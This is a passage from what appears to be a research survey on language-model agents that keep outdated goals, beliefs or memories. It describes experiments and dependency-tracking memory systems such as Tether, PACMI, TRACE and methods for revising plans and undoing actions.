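In another test, each model continued from its own history. After 15 quarters of maximising profit, the experimenters changed the goal in the prompt to low emissions without announcing it. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch to the new goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly switched when it reasoned before answering. The prompt no longer contained the old goal, so the only traces of it were the agent's past actions and the messages it had received.

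This supports the idea that past behaviour can keep an agent pursuing a goal after the goal's source has disappeared. But the effect depends on the task. Menon and colleagues also had agents order the queue in a simulated emergency room, where most models recovered fully after taking over from GPT-4o-mini.

### When a subgoal crowds out the task

Agents that divide up a task can drift from the overall goal even if each does its own part carefully. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* describes a verifier that repeatedly rejects answers that already meet the task's requirements. Checking an answer serves the overall goal only until the answer is good enough. After that, each rejection leads to another revision, which can turn a correct result into a wrong one.

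The paper proposes a separate model to supervise the work. At each step, the supervisor reads the overall goal and the work so far, and estimates whether intervening would change the outcome. If so, it writes an intervention. Without training, the supervisor raised a single agent's performance on seven question-answering benchmarks by 1.84 points. After training on comparisons of how runs ended with and without an intervention at the same point, it raised performance by 6.66 points with about one intervention per task. In a system with five roles, the untrained supervisor made results worse, while the trained one improved them by 5.34 points.

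The supervisor had no record of why each subgoal existed, so the task and the history were often enough to put an agent back on course. But the scores measure successful results, not how many interventions stopped a subgoal that had become pointless.

*STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 227 simulated tasks in which a change in the environment disrupts the original plan. For example, ticket prices may change while the agent is buying the cheapest flight. Some tasks become impossible, and the agent has to recognise this and tell the user. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 35.39 per cent of the tasks. Four models also attempted versions of the tasks without the changes, and all four did better on those.

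Hui and colleagues compared successful and failed runs and found three recurring errors:

- Agents kept following the old plan without checking the current state. One repeatedly tried a route after it had become blocked.
- They misread the cause of a failure. One treated a regulatory restriction as a technical fault and tried to recover from it in the wrong way.
- They adapted the plan but didn't check the result. One reallocated resources successfully and never noticed that they still didn't meet the full demand.

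The paper doesn't report how often each error occurred. In the first error, the agent may have lacked the information because it never looked for it, or it may have already had the information because a tool had returned an error. In either case, the goal still had a purpose. The agent with the blocked route still needed to reach its destination, so this is evidence about plans that can no longer work, not about subgoals that are no longer needed.

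### Dropping a conclusion that still has support

An agent can also overreact to the loss of a reason. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested ten open-weight models on a simple selection task. The model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody has it, the one with the highest score. In one case A has 7 points, B has 9 and C has 5, and B also has priority. The model chooses B. The experimenters then withdraw the statement that B has priority and ask again. B is still the right answer because it has the highest score.

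All ten models answered the first question correctly. After the withdrawal, they were right in 93.1 per cent of cases where the answer should change but only 46.7 per cent of cases where it should stay the same. Accuracy in the latter cases rose to 74.5 per cent when the models wrote out brief reasoning first. Some of this reasoning treated the candidate as ineligible when it had only lost its priority. On two tests of logical inference, accuracy also fell in cases where the answer should stay the same, from 63.1 to 30.9 per cent on one and from 52.7 to 28.6 per cent on the other.

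Instructing five of the models to review the remaining evidence raised accuracy by an average of 3.2 percentage points across four datasets in cases where the answer should stay the same. A general request to be accurate raised it by 1.4 points. Training on examples helped much more, but only part of the improvement carried over to other kinds of problems.

In the library example, a model that reacts like these might drop the mirror after the discovery about the key, even though Thursday's maintenance still justifies it. Park and colleagues tested fairly small models, with at most 32 billion parameters, so larger ones may make this mistake less often.

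### How close the experiments come to orphaned subgoals

| Study | Was the necessary information in view? | Main error | Relation to orphaned subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arike and colleagues | yes, with a rule for switching | keeping a temporary goal too long | close |
| Menon and colleagues | yes | keeping an old goal or what it left behind | close |
| *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* | mostly | continuing a subgoal after it had served its purpose | close, but not measured separately |
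| Hui and colleagues | sometimes | following a plan that no longer works | indirect |
| Chao and colleagues | yes for plain models, not always for memory systems | relying on an outdated belief | indirect |
| Park and colleagues | yes | dropping a conclusion that still has support | the opposite error |

Most of this evidence concerns information that models had in their context but didn't use. Only the analysis of LightMem measures how often the information was missing from the context. None of the experiments compares agents that store reasons for their subgoals with agents that don't, and the evidence that current scaffolds omit these reasons comes from their documentation.

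The experiments also don't test whether an agent stops without being told to when the reason for a subgoal is gone but the subgoal is still achievable. To test this in the library example, researchers would cancel Thursday's maintenance after the discovery about the key, let the hosting company keep making good offers, and record how long the agent kept negotiating.

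## Dependency records in the memory of language-model agents

Researchers have compared agents with and without recorded reasons, but for stored facts rather than subgoals. In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that publishes software and other objects and remembers which ones have passed verification. They compared a plain memory of facts with Tether, a memory that also records what each result depends on.

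### A failure reported far from where it matters

In one test history, a user asks the agent to verify three objects: a library called grouse v2, the model aspen v3 that the library uses, and the key onyx v4 that signs the model. All three pass, and the agent records this in its memory. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions in passing that a security advisory has revoked onyx v4. Six sessions after that, the user asks the agent to publish grouse v2.

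The library now fails, because an object passes only if it has no failure of its own and everything it rests on passes:

pass(v) = own(v) and pass(u) for every u that v rests on.

Here own(v) means that v itself has not failed. The memory still contains the record that grouse v2 passed, which was true when the agent wrote it. The advisory mentions only the key and the request mentions only the library, so neither connects the key to the library. With the plain memory, the agent published grouse v2 without checking it. Wang and colleagues define an object's distance as the number of links between it and the nearest failure, so the key is at distance 0, the model at 1 and the library at 2.

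### Why a better reader is not enough

Most memory systems retrieve a limited number of records for each request. Wang and colleagues argue that no model reading such a window can reliably tell an outdated record from a sound one:

1. Take two stores that both contain the record "grouse v2 passed". They are identical except that one also contains the revocation of onyx v4.
2. If the request retrieves nothing about onyx v4, the model receives exactly the same text from both stores.
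3. It therefore makes the same decision in both cases, or chooses with the same probabilities if its output is partly random.
4. Publishing is wrong in one case and holding the library back is wrong in the other. The model can avoid both errors only by checking the library again, and then the memory has saved no work.

The argument depends on the memory returning each record exactly as stored and on the window holding nothing about the failed object. A larger window can include a record about that object, but the model then has to put the chain together itself. The agent with the plain memory relied on an outdated pass in 975 decisions about objects downstream of a failure. In 657 of these, the window held nothing about the failed object, and the agent published in 645. In the other 318, the window included a record about it, and the agent still published in 199. The argument therefore covers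 about three-quarters of the mistakes, and weak reasoning over visible records accounts for the rest. Even when the models that wrote and read the memory could both see the whole store, the agent published 25 per cent of the failing downstream objects.

### What Tether writes and what it searches

An agent can usually see the premises behind a verdict when it reaches the verdict, but it can usually no longer see the verdict when one of those premises fails. Tether therefore records the dependencies when the agent reaches the verdict and uses them later.

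After each session, a language model reads the transcript and some retrieved records, then updates the memory. For each verification result, it stores the object, its version, and a value of true, false or null, where null means "not established". Tether adds a field called derived_from, listing the exact versions the result rests on. The model may downgrade an earlier pass, but under its instructions a new pass can come only from the verification tool, not from the model's own reasoning.

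Before each new request, a program searches the whole store, including records that the request doesn't retrieve. It treats a version as bad if its own result is false or null, or if a higher version of the same object appears anywhere in the store. It then follows the derived_from links and withdraws every pass that depends on a bad version, however many links away. In the example, the program withdraws the passes for both aspen v3 and grouse v2 because the key was revoked. The search needs no call to a language model and takes about 0.07 milliseconds.

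A withdrawn pass becomes null because losing a premise removes the grounds for the verdict without proving the opposite. The store may contain a mistaken link, or a newer version may have come out while the old one still works. A value of false would lead the agent to hold back objects that still pass, whereas null leads it to check them. Contraction in AGM theory and the label "out" in a truth maintenance system work the same way.

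Tether recalculates these withdrawals at every read instead of storing them. When Wang and colleagues tried storing them, unsafe publications downstream rose from 0.3 to 2.0 per cent. In later sessions, the model that updates the memory read the stored nulls and changed 53 of them back to passes. It also left a failed object's own pass in place more often.

### What the FALLOUT benchmark found

To test Tether, Wang and colleagues built FALLOUT, which generates simulated work histories. Its main dataset has 60 histories of 24 to 33 sessions each, covering software, research and manufacturing. A simulated user pastes in build logs, asks for checks and passes on failure notices, which identify only the failed object. Each failure comes at least five sessions after the verdicts it undermines. The agent discovers some failures through its own checks instead of through a notice.

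An agent without memory recorded each history once, so every memory system started from the same conversations. The tested agent then received 720 requests to publish a total of 2,903 objects. Its instructions were to reuse what was already established in its memory and check only the rest. The model throughout was OpenAI's gpt-6-luna.

The table shows what share of the failing objects the agent published and how many checks it made per object. Mem0 extracts and updates facts, A-Mem links related notes, and Graphiti builds a graph of facts that change over time.

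| Memory | Published, failed object itself | Published, downstream of a failure | Checks per object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, check everything | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Plain facts | 1.2% | 61.9% | 0.27 |
| Mem0 | 16.7% | 42.2% | 0.50 |
| A-Mem | 0.8% | 8.9% | 0.86 |
| Graphiti | 6.7% | 8.7% | 0.83 |
| Tether | 2.2% | 0.3% | 0.63 |

With plain facts, the agent published 55 per cent of failing objects one link away from the failure, and 71 per cent of those at least three links away. It published 844 of the 1,364 downstream objects with plain facts and 4 with Tether. The agent using Tether also made 37 per cent fewer checks than an agent that checked everything, mainly because it rarely rechecked objects that no failure had affected.

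A-Mem and Graphiti were fairly safe because the agent rechecked most objects when it used them, even before any failure had occurred. The simple alternative of withdrawing every earlier pass after any failure was as safe as Tether downstream but took 32 per cent more checks. The benchmark's failures arrive late and close together, which favoured this method. If failures kept arriving, the agent would check almost everything, like an agent that reconsiders all its subgoals after every piece of news.

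Wang and colleagues also tried leaving the passes in place and showing the agent the records behind each one. The agent then published 2.6 per cent of failing objects downstream and read 55 per cent more text, although it made slightly fewer checks. The model did worse working out the consequences itself than when a program worked them out. An agent might likewise benefit more from a program that acts on the reasons for its subgoals than from having those reasons in its context.

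Tether also withdrew 9.6 per cent of the passes that were still correct, because the store contained a reference to a higher version of something they depended on. Even after a successful recheck, Tether can withdraw the same pass again at the next read.

### When the dependency arrives separately

In the main dataset, the user states what an object depends on in the same message that asks for verification. In a smaller dataset of 20 histories, that information is sometimes in another session.

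| When the user states the dependency | Links that Tether recorded | Published downstream with Tether | Published downstream with plain facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the request to verify | 100% | 0.6% | 57.5% |
| In an earlier session | 84% | 9.4% | 58.9% |
| In a later session | 66% | 22.1% | 62.5% |

When the dependency came first, the model had to retrieve it while recording the verdict. It recorded all 274 links for which it retrieved the dependency and none of the other 52. When the dependency came later, the model had to amend a verdict it had already stored. It did so for only 162 of the 236 links where it could see the verdict, and for none of the 21 where it couldn't.

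The search worked well when Tether had the complete chain of links. The agent then published 1 of 370 failing objects, compared with 40 of 81 when a link was missing. When Wang and colleagues supplied the correct links, unsafe downstream publications fell from 9.1 to 0.2 per cent across the dataset.

With separate dependencies, A-Mem and Graphiti were safer than Tether, with unsafe publication rates of 2 to 3 per cent, but the agent checked nearly everything. When told to trust its memory, the agent published 37 per cent of failing objects downstream with A-Mem, 26 per cent with Graphiti and 12 per cent with Tether. Wang and colleagues advise checking everything if the links are incomplete and even one unsafe publication is unacceptable.

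Tether also depends on someone recording the failure. In a test with real security advisories for Go software, Tether prevented every unsafe publication downstream when the user forwarded the advisory and asked for a recheck. When the user only mentioned the advisory in passing, the model usually failed to mark the affected versions, and the agent published about two-thirds of them whether it used Tether or plain facts. A weaker model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, missed many links and failures even in the main dataset. With that model, the agent published 30 per cent of failing downstream objects using Tether and 78 per cent using plain facts.

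### Three other ways to track dependencies

In *PACMI*, a language model judges which memory new evidence directly replaces, and a program passes the change along the links between memories. If a hotel sells out, for instance, the memory that this news replaces is marked "superseded", a claim based on that memory "needs verification", and a decision based on the claim "historical only". The old text stays available for questions about the past. PACMI answered all of those questions correctly, while a competing method that rewrote memories in place answered only 42 per cent correctly. The benchmark supplies the links between memories, so it doesn't test whether a model can find them.

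Over 300 questions, PACMI made 3 errors and the best alternative made 29. When the experimenters stopped changes from passing along the links, PACMI made only 11 errors, which was not a statistically significant difference from 3 (p = 0.057). Each case had six old memories, and the new evidence was in the model's context 98.7 per cent of the time. Links should matter least under those conditions, according to the argument about bounded windows.

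*TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that leaves a team and returns after the others have changed the shared plan. When the agent returns, the system looks for hidden dependencies instead of relying on stored links. One call to a language model proposes later events that might undermine an old memory, and a second call judges each pair of memory and event. In one evaluation, the first step proposed 5,610 pairs and the second accepted 385.

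On the half of the STALE benchmark where one change undermines a different belief, TRACE was 18.5 to 27.5 percentage points more accurate than the best of the methods that used fewer tokens, but it used about 2.3 times as many. Without the search for hidden dependencies, its accuracy fell by 26 points. In a smaller comparison, CUPMem, which updates its records as information arrives, was 81 per cent accurate and TRACE was 59 per cent accurate, but CUPMem used four times as many tokens. When messages stated the changes explicitly, TRACE had no consistent advantage.

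In another test by Xiong and colleagues, TRACE kept 93 to 98 per cent of the information that was still valid and excluded over 98 per cent of the information that wasn't. Restoring the agent's whole memory let in all the outdated information, and starting from an empty memory lost everything that was still valid. A test of subgoals would need both measures too, because an agent that dropped every subgoal would have no orphaned ones but would also lose those that were still valid.

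The third system, described in *Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026), checks statements proposed in a conversation. A language model translates each utterance into operations such as observing, supporting or revising a claim, and a program uses these to maintain a map of what each claim depends on. The program accepts a proposed statement only if every claim it depends on still holds. This check needs no call to a language model, and its running time grows in proportion to the size of the map. Finding everything that a retraction affects takes less than a microsecond in a conversation of 2,000 turns.

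Given the correct dependencies in 64 scenarios, a program that followed the links all the way identified exactly the affected steps every time. When it followed only direct links, it did so in only 13 scenarios. GPT-4o also got all 64 right from a short extract and 61 from a text of 51,000 tokens, so the program's main advantage in this test was speed. On questions that required combining facts, some of which had since changed, accuracy was 4 to 13 per cent with ordinary retrieval and 64 to 74 per cent with the links. Some of that gain may come from leaving out replaced facts rather than from the links.

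| System | Who supplies the dependencies | Who decides that one has failed | Main measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tether, Wang and colleagues | a language model, when it records a verdict | a language model records the failure, and a program finds what rests on it | unsafe publications, checks |
| *PACMI* | the benchmark's annotations | a language model judges what new evidence replaces, and a program follows the links | correct answers |
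| TRACE, Xiong and colleagues | a language model, when the agent returns | a language model, unless an update states the change explicitly | correct answers, valid and invalid information admitted |
| Conversation verifier, He and colleagues | a language model, at each utterance | a language model identifies the revision, and a program follows the links | correct answers, affected claims, speed |

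### Changing the records from facts to subgoals

These four systems track facts, claims and past decisions. None of the papers tests whether their methods could also find orphaned subgoals. *REMM* (2026) comes close in one respect, because the robot memory it describes stores the completion of a goal together with the physical fact that shows it, such as an object being in its container. That record explains why the goal counts as achieved, but it is not a justification, which would explain why the agent wants to achieve the goal.

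The first change would be to record each subgoal's parent goal. The parent is the reason for the subgoal, but it also needs the subgoal in order to succeed, so a model that reads "replace the key so that we can pass the review" could easily record the review as depending on the key instead of the reverse. If the company then cancelled the review, the agent would still replace the key.

In Tether, a premise that passes keeps the verdict in place, but a parent goal no longer justifies its subgoals once the agent has achieved it, so the search would have to treat an achieved parent like a failed premise. When Tether returns null, the agent can call a verification tool that gives a definite answer. The hosting negotiation has no such tool, so the agent would have to re-examine the reasons or ask the user.

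The second change concerns subgoals with several reasons. Tether and the conversation verifier both require everything on an item's list to hold. As with Soar's support sets, the discovery about the key would withdraw the mirror subgoal even though the maintenance is still a reason for it. In the verifier, each new piece of support becomes another requirement, so adding support makes a claim easier to lose. *AutoResearch* (2026) describes a format that would suit subgoals better. It lists alternative sets of premises, any one of which is sufficient, and separately lists premises that are always required. For S3, the leaked key and the maintenance would belong to different sufficient sets, and the release would be a required premise.

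Choudhary (2026), in *Keep Your Receipts*, tested whether a language model can write such alternative sets for a knowledge graph. To audit them, he deleted some of the evidence and asked the model five times whether it would still reach the same conclusion. For narrow claims that two names meant the same thing, predictions from the recorded sets were right in 68 per cent of cases under one kind of deletion and 85 per cent under another. For summaries of several sentences, they were right in only 33 and 36 per cent, and every error was to keep a summary that the model would no longer have written. Recording separate sets for each sentence raised those figures to 100 and 88 per cent. A broad subgoal such as "get the website ready" might have the same problem, because each recorded reason might justify only part of the work.

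If Tether fails to record a link, an outdated pass verdict stays in place. If an agent recorded alternative reasons for a subgoal, as a truth maintenance system does, a missing reason could also make it drop a subgoal it still needs. The agent might miss a second reason because these often turn up after it has adopted the subgoal, and Tether recorded only 66 per cent of links when the dependency came after the verdict.

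The search would also have to start from the top goals and mark what they support, because S3 and S4 can depend on each other in a circle. Tether can start from failures because its objects never form such a circle.

The third change is a change in preference. Suppose the team wants a mirror because it doesn't want downloads to stop during the maintenance, then decides that a few hours offline would be fine. The maintenance is still due and no object has failed, so Tether's search would find nothing wrong. To withdraw S3, the agent would need a record of the preference, whose it was, and when it changed.

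*MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar case. An assistant stores a list of a person's important contacts, worked out from calendar entries, and the person then redefines "important". The list may now be wrong even though the calendar hasn't changed. A memory system that ignored such changes gave the right value in 7.5 per cent of affected cases. Another detected nearly every change and used a language model to recalculate the value, but was right in only 6.7 per cent. Exact recalculation by a program was right at least 91 per cent of the time, so the model's recalculation was the weak step. Judging whether a mirror is still wanted may be easier than recalculating a list, but the experiment doesn't show that.

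The person in that test announced the new definition, but people often change their preferences without saying so. Xiong and colleagues describe a user who first preferred familiar places and later talked about exploring new neighbourhoods without a plan. A cousin then suggested a guided tour with a rigid schedule. TRACE had both of the user's statements in memory but didn't recognise that the second undermined the first, and its advice still relied on the old preference. Recording the mirror's purpose wouldn't reveal an unannounced change like this, but with that record the coding agent would know what to ask the team before signing a hosting contract.

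## Keeping, repairing or dropping subgoals when the task changes

The team's answer may change the task when the agent is halfway through it and has already spent time, tool calls or money on finished subgoals. Starting again would waste the results that are still usable, but carrying on would answer a request the team has withdrawn. Chowdhury (2026), in *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision*, studied a third option, in which the agent decides separately what to do with each stored result.

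### A plan as a graph of stored results

In Chowdhury's graph, each node holds a subgoal, the agent's result for it and the resources used to obtain that result. Links show which nodes use which results. The user's request is a set of constraints, such as a location or a minimum rating. Each node also has a provenance list of the constraints that the agent consulted when it chose the subgoal or computed the result. A node depends on a constraint if the constraint is on its own list, or if it uses a result that depends on that constraint.

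When the request changes, each stored result gets one of three labels. "Keep" means the agent can reuse the result as it is, "patch" means a repair that takes little work is enough, and "discard" means the agent must recompute the result if it still needs it.

In the paper's example, an agent looking for a hotel has searched and filtered the results by location and then by rating. It still has to rank the remaining hotels.

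| The user says | Change | Search | Location filter | Rating filter | Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Also check the reviews" | constraint added | keep | keep | keep | add a step for reviews |
| "Never mind the fancy options" | constraint withdrawn | keep | keep | discard | patch the ranking step to cover more hotels |
| "I'd rather be near the airport" | constraint replaced | keep | discard | discard | filter again, then rank |

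In the last row, the user still wants the same rating, but the rating filter ran on a list of hotels in the wrong area. Checking only the rating constraint would not reveal the problem.

### Five conditions for a good revision

Chowdhury adapts five conditions from AGM, the theory of minimal belief change:

- Success: the revised plan meets the new request.
- Inclusion: the agent reuses only results that are valid under the new request.
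- Vacuity: results that don't depend on the change, directly or through other results, stay as they are.
- Consistency: no two results in the revised plan contradict each other.
- Minimality: no other plan that meets the new request costs less.

Inclusion makes a revision safe, and minimality reduces the work it takes. Minimality also rules out subgoals that the agent has yet to carry out and that nothing needs any more. The labels don't identify these orphaned subgoals because they show only whether a result is valid, but the plan that takes the least work leaves them out, as in Grant and colleagues' theory of intentions.

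### Why one node is not enough

Chowdhury proves that no deterministic rule can always satisfy both inclusion and minimality if it labels each node using only the node's own constraint and whether the user has changed that constraint. Two plans with two steps each are enough for the proof. In both, the first step fetches a list of hotels with their ratings, and the second keeps those with a high rating. The user then replaces the location.

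1. In plan A, the first step fetched ratings for the whole city, and the agent hasn't applied the location yet. Both results are still valid, so the cheapest course is to keep them.
2. In plan B, the first step fetched ratings only for hotels near the station. That list is now wrong, and so is the second step's result.
3. The rule has the same information about the second step in both plans, namely that it used the rating constraint and that this constraint hasn't changed. It therefore gives the second step the same label in both.
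4. If the label is "keep", the agent reuses a stale result in plan B. If it is "patch" or "discard", the agent pays for unnecessary work in plan A.

Choosing at random wouldn't help, because a rule that keeps the result with probability q makes a mistake with probability 1 − q in plan A and q in plan B.

The hosting negotiation in the library example has the same problem in reverse, because an agent that looks only at S4 can't tell whether anyone still needs the mirror.

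The rule also needs information about whether the results each node used are still valid. Chowdhury shows that adding this information is enough if an exact planner then finds the way to finish that takes the least work. A program can work out which results are still valid across the whole graph, so a language model only has to classify the change the user has made. The program then passes the consequences along the links. If the model classifies the change correctly and the provenance lists are complete, this design meets all five conditions.

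### One classification or many judgements

Chowdhury compared the two designs on CostBench, a travel-planning benchmark. Each of 120 requests was changed in three ways at each of three points in the plan, which gave 1,080 cases. Starting again cost 119.15 units on average, while a program with correct labels cost 67.95, or 43 per cent less. The last column below shows the share of the possible saving that each method achieved in the cases where some saving was possible.

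| Method | Correct answers | Share of possible saving |
|---|---|---|
| Start again | 100% | 0% |
| Continue the old plan | 0% | not applicable |
| Keep every result | 67% | not applicable |
| GPT-4o judges each result separately | 100% | 44% |
| GPT-4o classifies the change once, from paraphrased requests | 100% | 90% |
| Program with correct labels | 100% | 100% |

When the requests followed a fixed template, a single classification achieved the whole saving. With paraphrased requests, GPT-4o classified 140 of 150 correctly. All its errors came from the ambiguous remark "that's more than I need", which it misread as a change of preference. These errors were safe but wasteful, because the agent discarded results it could have kept.

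Separate judgements did much better on 150 tasks adapted from STT-Arena, the benchmark of disrupted plans. They achieved 98.5 per cent of the possible saving, although in one case GPT-4o kept a stale subgoal and the final answer was wrong.

Neither benchmark had results that several steps shared, or cases where repairing a result clearly differed from recomputing it. Chowdhury therefore generated 188 artificial graphs with 631 nodes in total. Each cell shows the share of the possible saving and, in brackets, how many stale results the agent reused.

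| Model | Judges each result alone | Also knows whether its inputs are valid | Classifies the change once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28% (30) | 52% (2) | 100% (0) |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% (0) | 60% (17) | 100% (0) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4% (1) | 15% (0) | 100% (0) |

In the middle column, the models had all the information the theory requires, so their errors came from reasoning about it. Tether's tests also supported leaving this step to a program. Without the "patch" label, even perfect labelling would have achieved only 76 per cent of the saving.

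### What the method assumes

These results come from three fairly old models from two companies, and the changes were templates or paraphrases rather than messages from real users. A longer conversation could make the single classification much harder. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave eight newer models tasks whose requirements changed over a simulated dialogue. In the hardest condition, Claude Opus 4.7 fully solved 18 per cent of the tasks, compared with 59 per cent when it received the final requirements in one message.

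Zhang, Cao and colleagues then added a tracker that deletes withdrawn requirements and any conclusions drawn from them. With Qwen3.5-122B as the agent, the average score rose from 0.367 to 0.467. Giving the agent the exact final requirements at the end of the dialogue raised the score to 0.549, still well below the 0.778 it scored when it received the task in one message, so knowing what had changed solved only part of the problem. The experiment didn't show that the tracker was better than a recap that used the same number of model calls.

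Chowdhury's method also needs complete provenance, because the agent may keep a stale result if a list omits a constraint. The agent could treat any node with undeclared dependencies as depending on everything, which is safe but means recomputing more results. In Chowdhury's tests, every step had exactly one governing constraint, and the test generator recorded it. A language model that writes its own lists will miss some dependencies, as Tether did when the dependency came in a separate session.

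Each step had only one constraint, so the tests also never included a subgoal with two independent reasons. The labels would handle such a subgoal the way Tether and Soar's support sets do: if the company withdrew the review, S3 would lose its "keep" label even though Thursday's maintenance was still a reason to keep it. The labels alone would not keep the mirror in the plan, though the planner might restore it.

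### Undoing what rested on a failed commitment

An agent's own conclusions can also fail. *DeepRewind*, the research agent that keeps a graph of its claims and plans, stores a trigger with each conclusion it accepts. The trigger fires when a sufficiently reliable source strongly contradicts the conclusion and the agent's confidence in it has fallen below 0.5. A program then withdraws the conclusion and any justification that served only that conclusion. It marks the plans and draft passages that depended on the conclusion as stale, but keeps findings that have other support.

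DeepRewind also tries to avoid accepting such conclusions in the first place. Before each one, a language model helps estimate the risk:

risk = (κ + λ + γ)/3 × (1 − t).

Here κ is how far the conclusion would narrow the competing hypotheses, λ is the share of the evidence that contradicts it, γ is the work needed to recover if it is wrong, and t is the chance that later research would expose the error. The agent holds back if the risk is above 0.35. With t at its default of 0.5, it holds back only when κ, λ and γ average more than 0.7.

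The table shows what each part contributed when GPT-4o was the agent. Recall is the share of a benchmark's reference findings that appeared in the final report.

| Version | Recall | Accepted conclusions that later evidence contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 16.2% | 31.7% |
| Records the graph | 16.3% | 31.5% |
| Also predicts the risk but doesn't act on it | 16.5% | 30.9% |
| Undoes failed conclusions but doesn't block risky ones | 17.8% | 31.2% |
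| Blocks risky conclusions but doesn't undo failed ones | 19.0% | 14.5% |
| Does both | 19.6% | 13.1% |

Recording dependencies made almost no difference until the agent acted on them, and blocking risky conclusions helped more than undoing failed ones. Undoing them couldn't lower the last column much, because that column counts contradicted conclusions even if the agent repaired the damage. Across three ways of choosing the agent's starting hypothesis, the full system reduced the share of contradicted conclusions by 59.1 per cent. Some failures remained because a missing link in the graph allowed a stale passage to survive.

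A second method starts from a memory that someone has already diagnosed as faulty. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, repair the damage in four steps:

1. Follow the recorded links forward to every claim, plan, action, answer and memory that used the faulty one. Coming later in time doesn't count as a link.
2. Spare any claim or plan that also cites at least one source outside the affected group.
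3. Delete the faulty memory and mark the unsupported steps as invalid.
4. Repeat only the invalid steps that bear on the final answer, then write a new answer.

Step 2 counts only outside sources, so S3 and S4 couldn't justify keeping each other after losing every other reason. S3 would be kept after the discovery about the key because it also cites the maintenance. Chowdhury's labels don't guarantee that result.

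But the check keeps the whole plan even if just one outside source supports only part of it. Suppose the agent had planned to rent the mirror for a month because replacing the key would take that long. The maintenance justifies renting it only for Thursday, yet the check would keep the plan to rent it for the whole month.

Wang, Yu and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4o on 150 cases in shopping, travel and customer support. They counted a case as recovered if the new answer was right. They then restarted each recovered case with the repaired memory to see whether the error came back.

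| Method | Recovered | Error came back | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 85.3% | 26.6% | 5.7 |
| Without the check for other support | 88.0% | 26.5% | 6.5 |
| Repeating nearly every step | 84.0% | 7.1% | 24.0 |
| A language model plans the repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 9.8 |

Checking for other support slightly reduced recovery but saved work and preserved every sound memory. Errors that returned after recovery are more worrying for an agent with outdated subgoals. In 78.1 per cent of recovered cases where the fault was an old memory that should have been deleted or replaced, the agent had corrected its answer but not its memory, and the error came back.

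The experiment also provides little evidence about withdrawing items that have lost all support. Of the 143 memories that might have needed withdrawing because they came from affected ones, 141 had another source, and the method withdrew none of the 143. With Gemini 3.6 Flash, the method also lost its lead over the model-planned repair, scoring 73.3 per cent against the repair's 74.0.

### Actions that the agent can't take back

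These methods repair only the agent's own records, so an agent that drops a subgoal still has to clean up after it, like the cook in the Soar example. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, divide actions by how far the agent can undo them:

- Idempotent actions, such as reading a price list, change nothing.
- Reversible actions, such as creating a file, have an exact inverse.
- Compensable actions leave a cost behind. The agent may be able to cancel a rented server, but only for a fee.
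- Irreversible actions can't be made good at all, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

No planning method can avoid the loss from a compensable action that conflicts with the new request, and after a conflicting irreversible action, the agent can't meet the request in full. The agent can only reduce the waste around these actions. Zhai and colleagues' method finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the change, returns to the point just before it, and plans again from there. In simulated tasks with DeepSeek-V3, the agent did about as well as after a full restart and wasted 14.6 times fewer steps.

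The method undoes all the reversible and compensable actions after that point, including unrelated ones. The proof that it is optimal compares it only with returning to other points. As with chronological backtracking, an agent that recorded dependencies could undo fewer actions.

Restoring an earlier state can also destroy someone else's work. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) had an agent edit a file, added a later edit by someone else, and then restored the copy saved before both edits, which removed them both. Merging the versions instead preserved the later edit when it was in a separate paragraph, but left overlapping edits unresolved.

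Unfinished calls are harder to handle, and Chowdhury's method excludes them. Suppose the coding agent has ordered a server but has had no reply when the company cancels the maintenance. The agent has no result to keep or discard yet. If it drops S3 and forgets the order, it may end up paying for a server that appears nowhere in its records.

In *Tracking State Footprints*, Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2026) propose changes to the services that agents use. An order for a server could be tentative until the agent confirms it, so an agent that no longer needed the server would not confirm. Services would also report when a change has taken effect, as well as when they have accepted the request. Each request would carry an identifier so that sending it twice didn't create two orders.

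Until services work this way, the agent has to rely on its own records. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it, so that the agent can find what to correct when a record proves wrong. Only 27 of the 435 works surveyed offered any way to roll back.

### When the history looks better than the world

After dropping a subgoal, an agent might clean up its history so that the old work no longer distracts it. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested the effect of changing the history while leaving the world as it was. They took 319 moments at which an agent filling in a grid, such as a weekly plan, had stored a wrong value. They restored each moment exactly, edited only the history, and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5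 continue. They then measured the share of the next two or three unresolved entries that ended up correct.

| What the model read | Correct entries |
|---|---|
| The original history | 50.1% |
| The same, plus a note with no useful content | 50.6% |
| The same, plus a true note giving the mistake and the right value | 65.8% |
| A false history in which the agent had entered the right value | 43.7% |

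The false history contained the right value, yet it led to worse results than leaving the mistake visible. The model may have treated that entry as finished. This can't fully explain the loss, because most of it was in other entries.

In a second experiment, an agent had just tried to change a database. The researchers independently varied whether the change was actually in the database and whether the history reported success or failure. The table shows how often the model completed the whole task.

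| | History reports success | History reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| Change is missing | 28.5% | 45.4% |
| Change is present | 48.9% | 38.5% |

In both rows, the true report gave the better result. For six of eight models, how much a success report helped depended on the actual state of the world, in the same direction and at the study's strict threshold. False failure reports also led to duplicates. In tasks where the change added a record, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51 per cent of runs after a false failure report, compared with 4 per cent after a true success report.

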